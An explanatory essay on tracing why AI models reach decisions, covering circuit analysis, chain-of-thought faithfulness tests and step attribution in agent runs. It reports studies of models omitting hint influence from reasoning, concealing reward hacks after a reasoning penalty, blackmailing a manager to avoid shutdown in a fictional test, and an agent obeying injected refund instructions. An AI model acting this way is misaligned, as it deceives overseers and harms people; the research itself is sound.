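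Much of the disagreement comes from how large a circuit each combination selects. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about whether the early, middle or late layers contributed most. This is the fairer measure of disagreement about where a computation happened. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the real circuits do contain information, though less than one confident statement would suggest.

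The circuits do not appear to be different descriptions of one mechanism, because they should then succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, which is hardly more than chance given how often each was right.

Mahale proposes that analysts list the choices a competent colleague could defend, run them all, and report what share of the results supports the published statement. A regulator could then require a share of 80% or more. The test covered only one small model from 2019 and looked at circuits for one whole task. Tracing a single decision doesn't require a sample of prompts, but the result can still depend on the altered prompt, the replacement values and the pruning threshold.

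### Many explanations that fit, even in random networks

Even perfect measurements would not always identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to examine every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its answers perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a system of logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

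The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that matched them under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 places. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in language models, but researchers cannot list every circuit in a large model to check.

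*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how this happens in a network with four parts. An input X, either 0 or 1, goes to two nodes, A and B, which both copy it. The output is 1 if A or B is 1. Three circuits reproduce the network's ordinary behaviour, and two of them are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. Interventions can:

| Test | Full network | A only | B only | A and B |
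|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, with A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, with B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes passes every test. It also agrees with Halpern's definition, under which A and B together are the actual cause of the output when X is 1. Part of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from asking the easier question of which circuits could produce the behaviour, instead of what did produce it. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidates. Even in a toy XOR network, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* could identify the best set of neurons by swapping activations between runs, but could not distinguish between several versions of that set with different connections.

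When several explanations pass all the available tests, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one. For a refused applicant, an investigator might report that the debt ratio could have affected the answer through either of two routes in the network, and that the tests could not distinguish between them.

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Similarly, interpretability researchers have obtained plausible features, circuits and matching algorithms from untrained networks with random weights.

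One remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If B copies yield k results at least as good as the real one, the estimated probability of such a result by chance is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. In another model, probes for the location of places beat the random copies in the final layers, so the test can confirm a finding as well as discredit one.

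A probe that beats a random-network baseline shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model used it. A lender might be able to read a neighbourhood's minority share from a model's activations even if that figure had no effect on the model's decision to refuse a loan. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a similar point about claims that models have access to the causes of their own answers. In its experiments, favourable statistics were not enough to support such claims without a control for each rival account, such as the possibility that a model's explanation depends on its answer instead of on the cue that led to the answer.

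Developers could also settle some choices before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes models whose outputs divide into contributions from a fixed library of concepts, measured against a fixed baseline. Two analysts would then at least use the same variables, whereas Halpern's definition lets each analyst choose their own. This wouldn't help with models already in use, and the shared concepts may not capture the causes that matter in a particular case.

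### Whether to aim for the full mechanism

These difficulties have intensified a dispute over what interpretability should aim for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for detailed understanding in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers train models instead of designing their behaviour line by line, so a model might learn to deceive without anyone intending it, and a deceptive model could behave well when tested. Amodei wants something like a brain scan that would reveal such problems directly, and he set a goal of reliably detecting most of them by 2027. He also points out that lenders must be able to explain mortgage decisions, so they can't use opaque models to make them.

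The strongest support for this position is that different causes can produce the same behaviour. If two loan programs always give the same answers but refuse some applicants for different reasons, no test of their inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that detailed mechanistic interpretability can succeed. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models resemble other complex systems, such as the weather or the brain, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few parts that people can understand. A model may take up a terabyte, and a description short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out almost all of it. Meteorologists work with pressure and temperature rather than individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott likewise favour studying patterns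 across a whole network before its smallest parts.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, takes a position between these two. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues explain why their team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They prefer to start with a concrete safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest method first. Partial understanding can then be shown to be useful even without a complete account. Méloux and colleagues offer some philosophical support in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, with an example from physics. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

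*The Dead Salmons* argues that anyone who believes a network runs one true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others. It favors the pragmatists' view that explanations should be judged by their usefulness, but this still requires controls, because a method can score well on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to the network's learned computation. Usefulness also depends on the purpose. An engineer may be satisfied with a probe that predicts most bad refusals, while an applicant who wants to know what caused one refusal needs an account that is true of that case.

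The compression argument applies less strongly to a trace of one decision than to an account of a whole model. Only a few hundred features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder are active on an average token, few enough for a person to read through. But pruning an attribution graph lowers its completeness, so even the chain behind a single token may lose a good deal when researchers make it short enough to follow.

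## Whether a model's written reasoning caused its answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes in hundreds of steps. A model assessing a loan application might write that the applicant's debts are 45% of income, above the ceiling of 43%, and conclude that the lender should refuse. A person can read this apparent causal chain in minutes, but it explains the decision only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the output.

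### When the answer depends on the text

In the notation of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model M first draws its reasoning c from the prompt x, and then draws its answer y from both:

c ~ M(· | x)

y ~ M(· | x, c)

The forward passes that produce the answer take both the prompt and the written reasoning as input, so the reasoning can cause the answer. But if the model can work out the answer from the prompt alone, it may give the same answer whatever the reasoning contains.

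The harder the problem, the less able a model is to answer it without using its written reasoning. Within one forward pass, a step that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the pass can contain. A model gets around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which the next forward pass can read from the first layer onwards.

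Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained 12-layer models on invented facts and on questions that link several facts, such as which country contains the headquarters of Alice's employer. They then tested the models on linked questions about names that had not appeared in any linked question during training. Models trained to answer directly got none right, while models trained to write the intermediate steps got them all right. Twelve layers are enough to do two look-ups without written steps, so the text probably also helped the models learn a general method.

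Even in this simple setting, a model's answer did not always follow from its written steps. When the task was to find the one name that met two conditions, the models wrote 93% of the intermediate steps correctly but got only 1% of the answers right. Early in training, models often gave right answers after skipping or contradicting the steps that should have led to them.

A model can also write out its reasoning after it has already reached a conclusion. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" active before it wrote the line that ended in that word. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

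### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness gives the model a reason to change its answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Researchers:

1. ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer;
2. ask it again with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)";
3. keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted one;
4. count how many of these mention the hint in the reasoning.

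Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the most influential version in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests of knowledge and science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are not evidence that the reasoning is complete. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

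Young repeated the test on 12 open models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. In 10,276 cases a hint changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The share also depended on the type of hint. It was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone.

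Newer models can therefore do much better than the 2025 figures, but the numbers are rough. Three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The study also ran each combination of model, question and hint only once, so some answers may have switched for reasons other than the hint, such as rounding differences on a busy server.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so a low score has more than one possible explanation. For example, the professor's opinion might make the model recall facts that favour B, and those facts might then produce the answer. The written reasoning would be incomplete, but its contents would still have contributed to the answer. The text can also mention a hint that did not influence it. Researchers therefore have to change a sentence in the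 reasoning to find out how it affected the answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The simplest test is to interrupt the model after a given sentence and make it answer immediately. If its answers change once the next sentence is included, that sentence seems to matter. Other early tests reworded the reasoning or inserted mistakes into it.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) show how an early cut-off can mislead. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430 and worked out the correct answer of 19.

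Sentence 13 sharply raised the model's chance of ending with the right answer. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence doesn't reveal this effect, because the model has chosen a better method but not yet carried it out. The test makes the later calculations look responsible, though the model would almost certainly have made them once it had chosen the method.

Handwritten edits can also mislead an investigator, who may see no change in the answer and wrongly conclude that the reasoning played no part. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other contexts had almost no effect, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit what came before.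 When the researchers drew new sentences from the model until one expressed the same idea, the effects were much larger, and some insertions eliminated blackmail entirely.

### Resampling from one sentence

Bogdan and colleagues proposed letting the model finish its reasoning many times from the same point. To test a sentence S, they:

1. keep everything before S and generate 100 continuations that begin with S;
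2. generate 100 more in which the model writes a new sentence in place of S;
3. discard continuations whose new sentence means much the same as S;
4. compare the final answers in the two groups.

They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two groups give each answer equally often:

importance(S) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)], summed over all answers a.

Here p(a) is the share of continuations without S that end in answer a, and q(a) is the share with S. Suppose that 90% of continuations end in a refusal if the model writes "the ratio is above the ceiling", and 50% do if it writes something else. The importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

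The researchers applied this method to 20 responses on difficult maths problems. On average, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not fully handle overdetermination.

The method requires a lot of computation. An average response had 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each means about 14,400 partial responses. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring, but this is not a major drawback when investigating a past refusal. The investigator does need a model that will continue from the middle of its recorded reasoning. The method also measures a change in probability, which does not establish that this particular refusal would have become an approval. Researchers can resample whole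 steps of an agent's run in the same way.

### A stated reason with little effect

Removing a sentence once is not always enough, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea did not reappear in the rest of the reasoning, counted how many attempts this took, and measured the effect on the outcome.

They used this method on a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that a manager will shut it down at five o'clock and that the manager is having an affair. Four open reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail. Their reasoning included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

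These statements were the easiest to remove. They usually stopped reappearing after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome, 0.002 corresponds to moving a 50% chance by about three percentage points. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail, such as emailing the manager about the affair, had more influence.

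Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival look more like rationalisations than causes. They don't rule out that something like self-preservation operated inside the network independently of those sentences. Resampling tests only the effect of the written text, so it would miss a motive that didn't need to be written down to influence the answer.

### How an unmentioned hint changes the reasoning

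Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study how a hint influences an answer when the reasoning never mentions it. They chose 40 questions on which a hint raised the chance of a particular wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each question they picked one response that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then put the first sentence of that response's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The method is similar to activation patching, but it moves text between runs instead of activations.

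Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint and moved it into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Models that saw the hint also wrote "Wait", which often begins a correction, 30% less frequently. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint shifts many small choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider, and the resulting text then leads to the answer.

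The second example is closer to a loan decision. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read CVs for an IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. Only the name on each CV changed, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Models almost never mention such influences in their reasoning, but the names affected which considerations came up, and those considerations affected the decision. For example, calling a candidate overqualified made a rejection more likely. Across eight CVs, differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. This figure comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence than the resampling results, and the statistical test was significant for only five of the eight CVs.

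If the share of minority residents in a neighbourhood affected a loan refusal in this way, the written reasoning could accurately show that concern about debt led to the refusal. But it would leave out why the model cited debt for this applicant and not for another with the same debts.

### Important sentences that look ordinary

Du and colleagues published a larger resampling study in September 2026. They define the value V of a point in the reasoning as the share of continuations from that point that reach the original answer. The advantage of a step is the value just after it minus the value just before it. Unlike the divergence, the advantage shows whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it.

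In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences saying it might have made an error. The first left the value unchanged, but the second led the model to find a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised the value from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the value by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps qualified when Qwen3-1.7B answered maths questions with its longer "thinking" mode off, and the share was even lower with it on.

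They then tested whether other language models could pick out these steps by reading the text. The best general-purpose judge scored about one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allows. Models trained for the task did better, though mainly on wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps these models rated most important, 55–60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8–16% when it was right. A human reader might do better or worse, but how important a step sounds is not a reliable guide to whether it is consequential.

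A step with a small advantage may still have affected the answer. Suppose the model always works out the same sub-result when it evaluates a logical formula. The answer may depend on that result, but the advantage of writing it is zero because the model would have written it anyway. Bogdan and colleagues' measure is closer to the but-for test because it compares a sentence with alternatives that have a different meaning. In practice, it works poorly in such cases because the model hardly ever produces such an alternative.

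Du and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 accounts of moral conflicts in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting the opposite. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of responses without the cue and 15% with it. When given the cue, the model agreed with it 95% of the time. Often the outcome was nearly certain from the start, so even a sentence that mentioned the cue didn't change it. A hint test would still count such a response as faithful because it mentions the cue.

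This finding and nudged reasoning, in which the text gradually builds up to the hinted answer, may both hold because the experiments differed. Macar and colleagues removed the hint before resampling, whereas Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt. The same reasoning could be enough to produce an answer by itself and still add nothing while the cue is present, as in the example of a loan refused on two grounds when either would have been enough.

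### A penalty that changed the text more than the behaviour

Training can weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training task without doing what its designers wanted. A model can avoid such a penalty by reward hacking less or by writing less about it.

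Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Words related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

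If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large runs.

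The reliability of the written reasoning therefore depends on how the developer trained the model. If training discouraged a model from mentioning its shortcuts, its reasoning could look as clean as that of a model that took none, and someone tracing a decision could not tell the two apart from the text alone.

### Asking the model for its reasons afterwards

An applicant could also ask the model why it refused the loan. Software adds the question to the text, and the model runs new forward passes to produce a reply. This reply has its own causes, including the wording of the question, new random draws, and training that favours sensible-sounding explanations. Like the numbered reasons in the mortgage audit, it was produced after the refusal, so it could not have caused it.

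The reply may still be accurate, since the model can usually read its earlier text and draw on activations at those positions. But the model could also infer a plausible reason from the application and the word "Deny", as an outside reader might. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one, but their attribution graph had shown a different method.

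People have similar difficulties explaining their own choices. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. The paper is about models that explain human decisions, but one of its proposed checks also suits models that explain their own. An investigator could change "Deny" to "Approve" in the record and ask the model for its reasons again. If the model defends the approval just as fluently, the fluency of its earlier explanation is not evidence of what caused the refusal.

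There are few figures on the accuracy of self-reports. The closest in Young's study compare the reasoning with the answer that followed it. A keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers, though such a search can also count mentions of hints that had no effect. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the models were asked only for an answer, not for what had influenced it. Either way, the many users who see only the final answer will miss most of these acknowledgements.

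Statements a model makes without being asked need the same caution. In one 2026 case, a model's stated belief misled the people investigating its actions.

### The case for relying on written reasoning

Despite these problems, written reasoning has an advantage over every method that looks inside the network, because anyone can read it, including other models. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that the older model GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by the stronger o3-mini by reading its reasoning. Checking the reasoning could be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs. A company can run such a monitor on millions of responses, whereas resampling even one response takes thousands of continuations.

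Monitoring also requires less from the written reasoning than tracing does. A monitor succeeds if the reasoning raises suspicion, even if the suspicious sentence had no effect on the action. The blackmail statements would have been an excellent warning even though they explain the action poorly. An investigator can read the reasoning to find possible causes quickly, then test them by resampling or by editing the prompt.

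The argument is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without writing. If a correct answer requires more successive steps than one forward pass allows, some of the computation has to go through the text. Du and colleagues cite two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. Even then, the model may use the words differently from how a reader would understand them, and the text may leave out what influenced the steps.

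Many loan decisions are fairly simple. The models in the mortgage audit made their decisions from eight facts without writing any reasoning first, so a model that did write out its reasoning about the same application might not need the text to reach its answer. An agent that had to add up a year of bank transactions would probably depend much more on its written reasoning.

This argument also holds only if models must do long computations in their text. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed reports that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the text. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warned that OpenAI could scale up the technique until little or no reasoning was visible. The reports described Astra's use of it as limited, and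 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving the ability to monitor written reasoning is a core goal of the company's research. With enough hidden recurrence, a model could solve a hard problem without writing down any of the necessary steps.

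## Finding which step of an agent's run decided the outcome

Suppose the loan agent retrieves a policy, runs an affordability calculator and then refuses the loan. An investigator who suspects that the policy caused the refusal can replace it and let the agent continue from there. But the agent then chooses every later step again, with new random draws, so the outcome may change for reasons unrelated to the policy. Before measuring what the retrieval contributed, the investigator has to decide what should happen in the rest of the run.

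*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software for changing a recorded run at a chosen step. A developer can sample a new action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the text the agent has seen, or switch to another model from that step on. The software keeps everything before the change and runs the agent from that point many times. Resampling is the basic test because it produces only actions the agent might have taken anyway. Mahale uses the same five operations and avoids deleting steps, since that would put the agent in situations it never normally meets.

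### Three effects of one step

Let y be the original outcome, expressed as a number, and let a′_k be a redrawn action for step k. Mahale defines three effects, which differ only in what happens after step k:

- **Total effect with fresh draws:** T_fresh(k) = E[Y | do(a_k = a′_k), new random draws after k] − y
- **Total effect with fixed draws:** T_fixed(k) = E[Y | do(a_k = a′_k), original random draws after k] − y
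- **Direct effect:** D(k) = E[Y | do(a_k = a′_k), original actions after k] − y

E stands for the average over many repetitions. With fixed draws, a later step can change only if step k changes the information it receives. The direct effect excludes these changes by keeping every later action as it was. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect with fixed draws gives the mediated effect, the part that passed through later steps.

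If the outcome is the agent's last action, such as writing "Deny", pinning the later actions also pins the outcome, so every earlier step has a direct effect of zero. The direct effect is informative when the outcome depends on several steps, or when the investigator doesn't pin the last one.

An experiment that alters a step in an agent's run shows what would have happened in that run only if it keeps the run's original random draws or actions. If it keeps neither and uses fresh draws, it shows what tends to happen after such a change. According to *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), most experiments that alter an agent's steps measure this general tendency but describe it as a result about the one run.

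### A chain with two idle steps

Mahale compares the three effects on an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

1. An idle step draws 0 or 1 with equal probability, and nothing later uses the result.
2. A retrieval also draws 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. A second idle step does the same as the first.
4. A tool call copies the retrieval's value if its random number u is below 0.9, and reverses it otherwise.

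The outcome is

Y = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call.

The 0.9 is the chain's fidelity and the first 0.5 is the retrieval's direct weight. In the original run, the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, with u = 0.770, so y = 1.

With fresh draws, redrawing the first idle step also redraws the retrieval and the tool call. Both then average 0.5, so Y averages 0.5 and the effect is −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval gives the same result. Redrawing the second idle step or the tool call leaves the retrieval at 1, and the tool call then returns 1 nine times in ten, so Y averages 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and the effect is −0.05.

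With fixed draws, redrawing an idle step changes nothing, because the later steps reuse their random numbers and return the same values. Redrawing the retrieval has an effect of −0.50, because with u still at 0.770, the tool call copies whatever the retrieval returns, so Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. To find the retrieval's direct effect, we hold the tool call at 1. Y is then 0.5 or 1, which averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 passes through the tool call.

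| Step | Total effect, fresh draws | Total effect, fixed draws | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Mahale proves that the ties in the fresh-draws column occur on every run of this chain, so neither more repetitions nor a minimum effect size could separate the idle step from the retrieval.

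### When the decisive step scores zero

With fixed draws, every idle step scores zero, but a step that is not idle can also score zero. On one run in ten, u is 0.9 or more and the tool call reverses the retrieval's value. One value is then 1 and the other 0, so Y is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns, and the retrieval's total effect is zero. Its total effect with fresh draws is also zero on these runs.

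The retrieval still affected these runs, with a direct effect of size 0.25. Halpern's definition also counts it as an actual cause, because the outcome changes if we hold the tool call at its actual value and change the retrieval. The two routes from the retrieval to the outcome happened to cancel. A total effect of exactly zero requires equal weights, but unequal weights can still cancel most of the direct effect. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a reversed run in which the retrieval returned 1 has a direct effect of −0.3 but a total effect of only −0.1.

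The direct effect also has a weakness: the estimate depends partly on a situation that rarely occurs, as in Halpern's case of the poison and the antidote. In the original example, if the redrawn retrieval returns 0, the test still keeps the tool call pinned at 1, a combination the chain produces only one time in ten. Mahale recommends reporting how likely the pinned actions were, separately for repetitions in which the redrawn step changed and those in which it didn't.

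A step can also score zero because redrawing it never produces a different action. If the fidelity were 1, the tool call would always copy the retrieval, so every redraw of the call would give the same value. An agent that always takes the most probable token has this problem at every step. Investigators therefore need to report how often redrawing a step changed the action, and force a different action at steps where it never did.

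The share of a step's influence that passed through later steps is misleading when the step's direct and indirect effects oppose each other. A retrieved document, for example, might support approval directly but also lead a later checking step to raise a flag. In one of Mahale's examples, the direct effect is −0.10 and the effect through later steps is +0.40, for a total of +0.30, so the share that passed through later steps would be 133%. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share before noticing the problem, which statisticians described in the 1990s.

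### The last significant step and the largest effect

Shah's software uses fresh draws, so it has to handle idle early steps differently. It selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, the last point at which deciding again could have changed the outcome.

When Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain, it selected the tool call every time. In 52 of those runs, however, the retrieval had the largest total effect with fixed draws. Both results are correct, because the tool call was the last step at which the outcome could still change, while the retrieval's value made most of the difference to that outcome. A refused applicant might therefore read in one report that the calculator decided the outcome and in another that an outdated policy did.

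The two rules sometimes agree. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent receives a message with instructions to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Shah's software identifies the decision to pay, because the refund call only carried it out. In Mahale's chain, the tool call could still reverse the retrieval's value. With a fidelity of 1, it could not, so Shah's rule would select the retrieval.

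### Sharing random draws between runs that diverge

To keep the draws fixed, an investigator gives each step of the edited run the random numbers it had in the original. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that reusing the seed is not enough, because an edit that adds or removes tokens shifts the numbers to different positions. The keyed draws that Mahale recommends avoid this shift, but the same number can still produce a different token because the edit changes the probabilities.

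Suppose the original probabilities of tokens A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the edit changes them to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Laid end to end from 0 to 1, they cover these stretches:

| Token | Original run | Edited run | Length of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.2 |

The two runs pick the same token only if the shared number falls in an overlap, so they agree 60% of the time. Other ways of sharing randomness can do better, but there is a limit. Both runs can pick token i at most as often as the run in which it is less likely. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, then

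agreement ≤ Σ min(p_i, q_i) = 1 − TV(p, q),

where TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i| is the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart the probabilities are. Here it is ½ (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3, so agreement cannot exceed 70%.

A method called maximal coupling reaches this limit. It keeps the original token with probability q_i/p_i, or always if that ratio is 1 or more. If it doesn't keep the token, it draws a new one from the tokens that became more likely, in proportion to how much each one gained. In the example, it always keeps B and C and keeps A 40% of the time, so the total probability of keeping the original token is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7. The software needs both sets of probabilities, which requires an extra forward pass if the lender didn't store the originals.

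The choice of method matters more with a vocabulary of realistic size. Mahale held the total variation distance at 0.18 and simulated vocabularies of 32 to 100,000 tokens. With maximal coupling, the two samples matched 82% of the time at every size, while with one shared number per token they matched between 63% and 0.4% of the time. Mahale has not tested either method on a language model. Even with 90% agreement per token, two runs would match for 20 tokens in a row only about 12% of the time.

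More agreement may not mean a more accurate answer about the original run. If the recorded number in the example is 0.75, the original run picked B, and a sampler that uses stretches would pick C after the edit. A sampler that adds noise to each token's score would keep B, because B's probability grew by a larger factor than C's. The two samplers give every token the same odds but give different answers about what would have happened. Chatzi and colleagues therefore argue that the question has no definite answer unless we know how the software turned random numbers into tokens.

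The researchers reused recorded noise with two open models of about 8 billion parameters. Across 4,000 edited answers, the new text stayed closer to the original than it did with fresh noise, but small edits could still have large effects. When they changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in a generated story, the opening stayed the same, but the captain ended up reunited with a lost sweetheart instead of losing everyone's love.

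Chatzi and colleagues also separated direct from total effects in a single generated text. Llama 3 8B wrote census records for 114 fictional people, listing sex before occupation and income. The researchers changed the sex, then regenerated either everything after it to measure the total effect on income, or only the income to measure the direct effect. Changing the sex left income the same or lowered it for most of the men, and left it the same or raised it for most of the women. The effect varied more when occupation and other attributes could also change. The original men and women had identical median incomes, so comparing the medians would have missed the effect.

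If nobody recorded the noise, an investigator can use the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) to draw noise values consistent with the tokens the model produced. Many values fit the same text, so the method gives a range of possible alternative runs instead of the one that would have occurred.

### Dividing responsibility among several steps

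Redrawing one step at a time can count the same failure twice. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, but the two steps together raised the chance of failure by only 0.91, from 0.09 to 1.

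Shah's software can instead calculate Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in set S keep their original actions and the agent redraws all the others. The Shapley value of step k is

φ_k = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)],

where S contains the steps that come before k in a given order. In the example, v is 0.09 with neither step held, 0.3 with one and 1 with both. The first step adds 0.21 if we hold it first and 0.70 if we hold it second, so its value is 0.455. The second step has the same value, and together they account for the full 0.91. In a simulated run of this kind, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an idle third.

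Equal shares don't show how the steps combined. If either step had been enough to cause the failure, as in the refusal on two sufficient grounds, the values would again be equal, at 0.245 each. An investigator who reports Shapley values should therefore also report what happens when each step changes alone.

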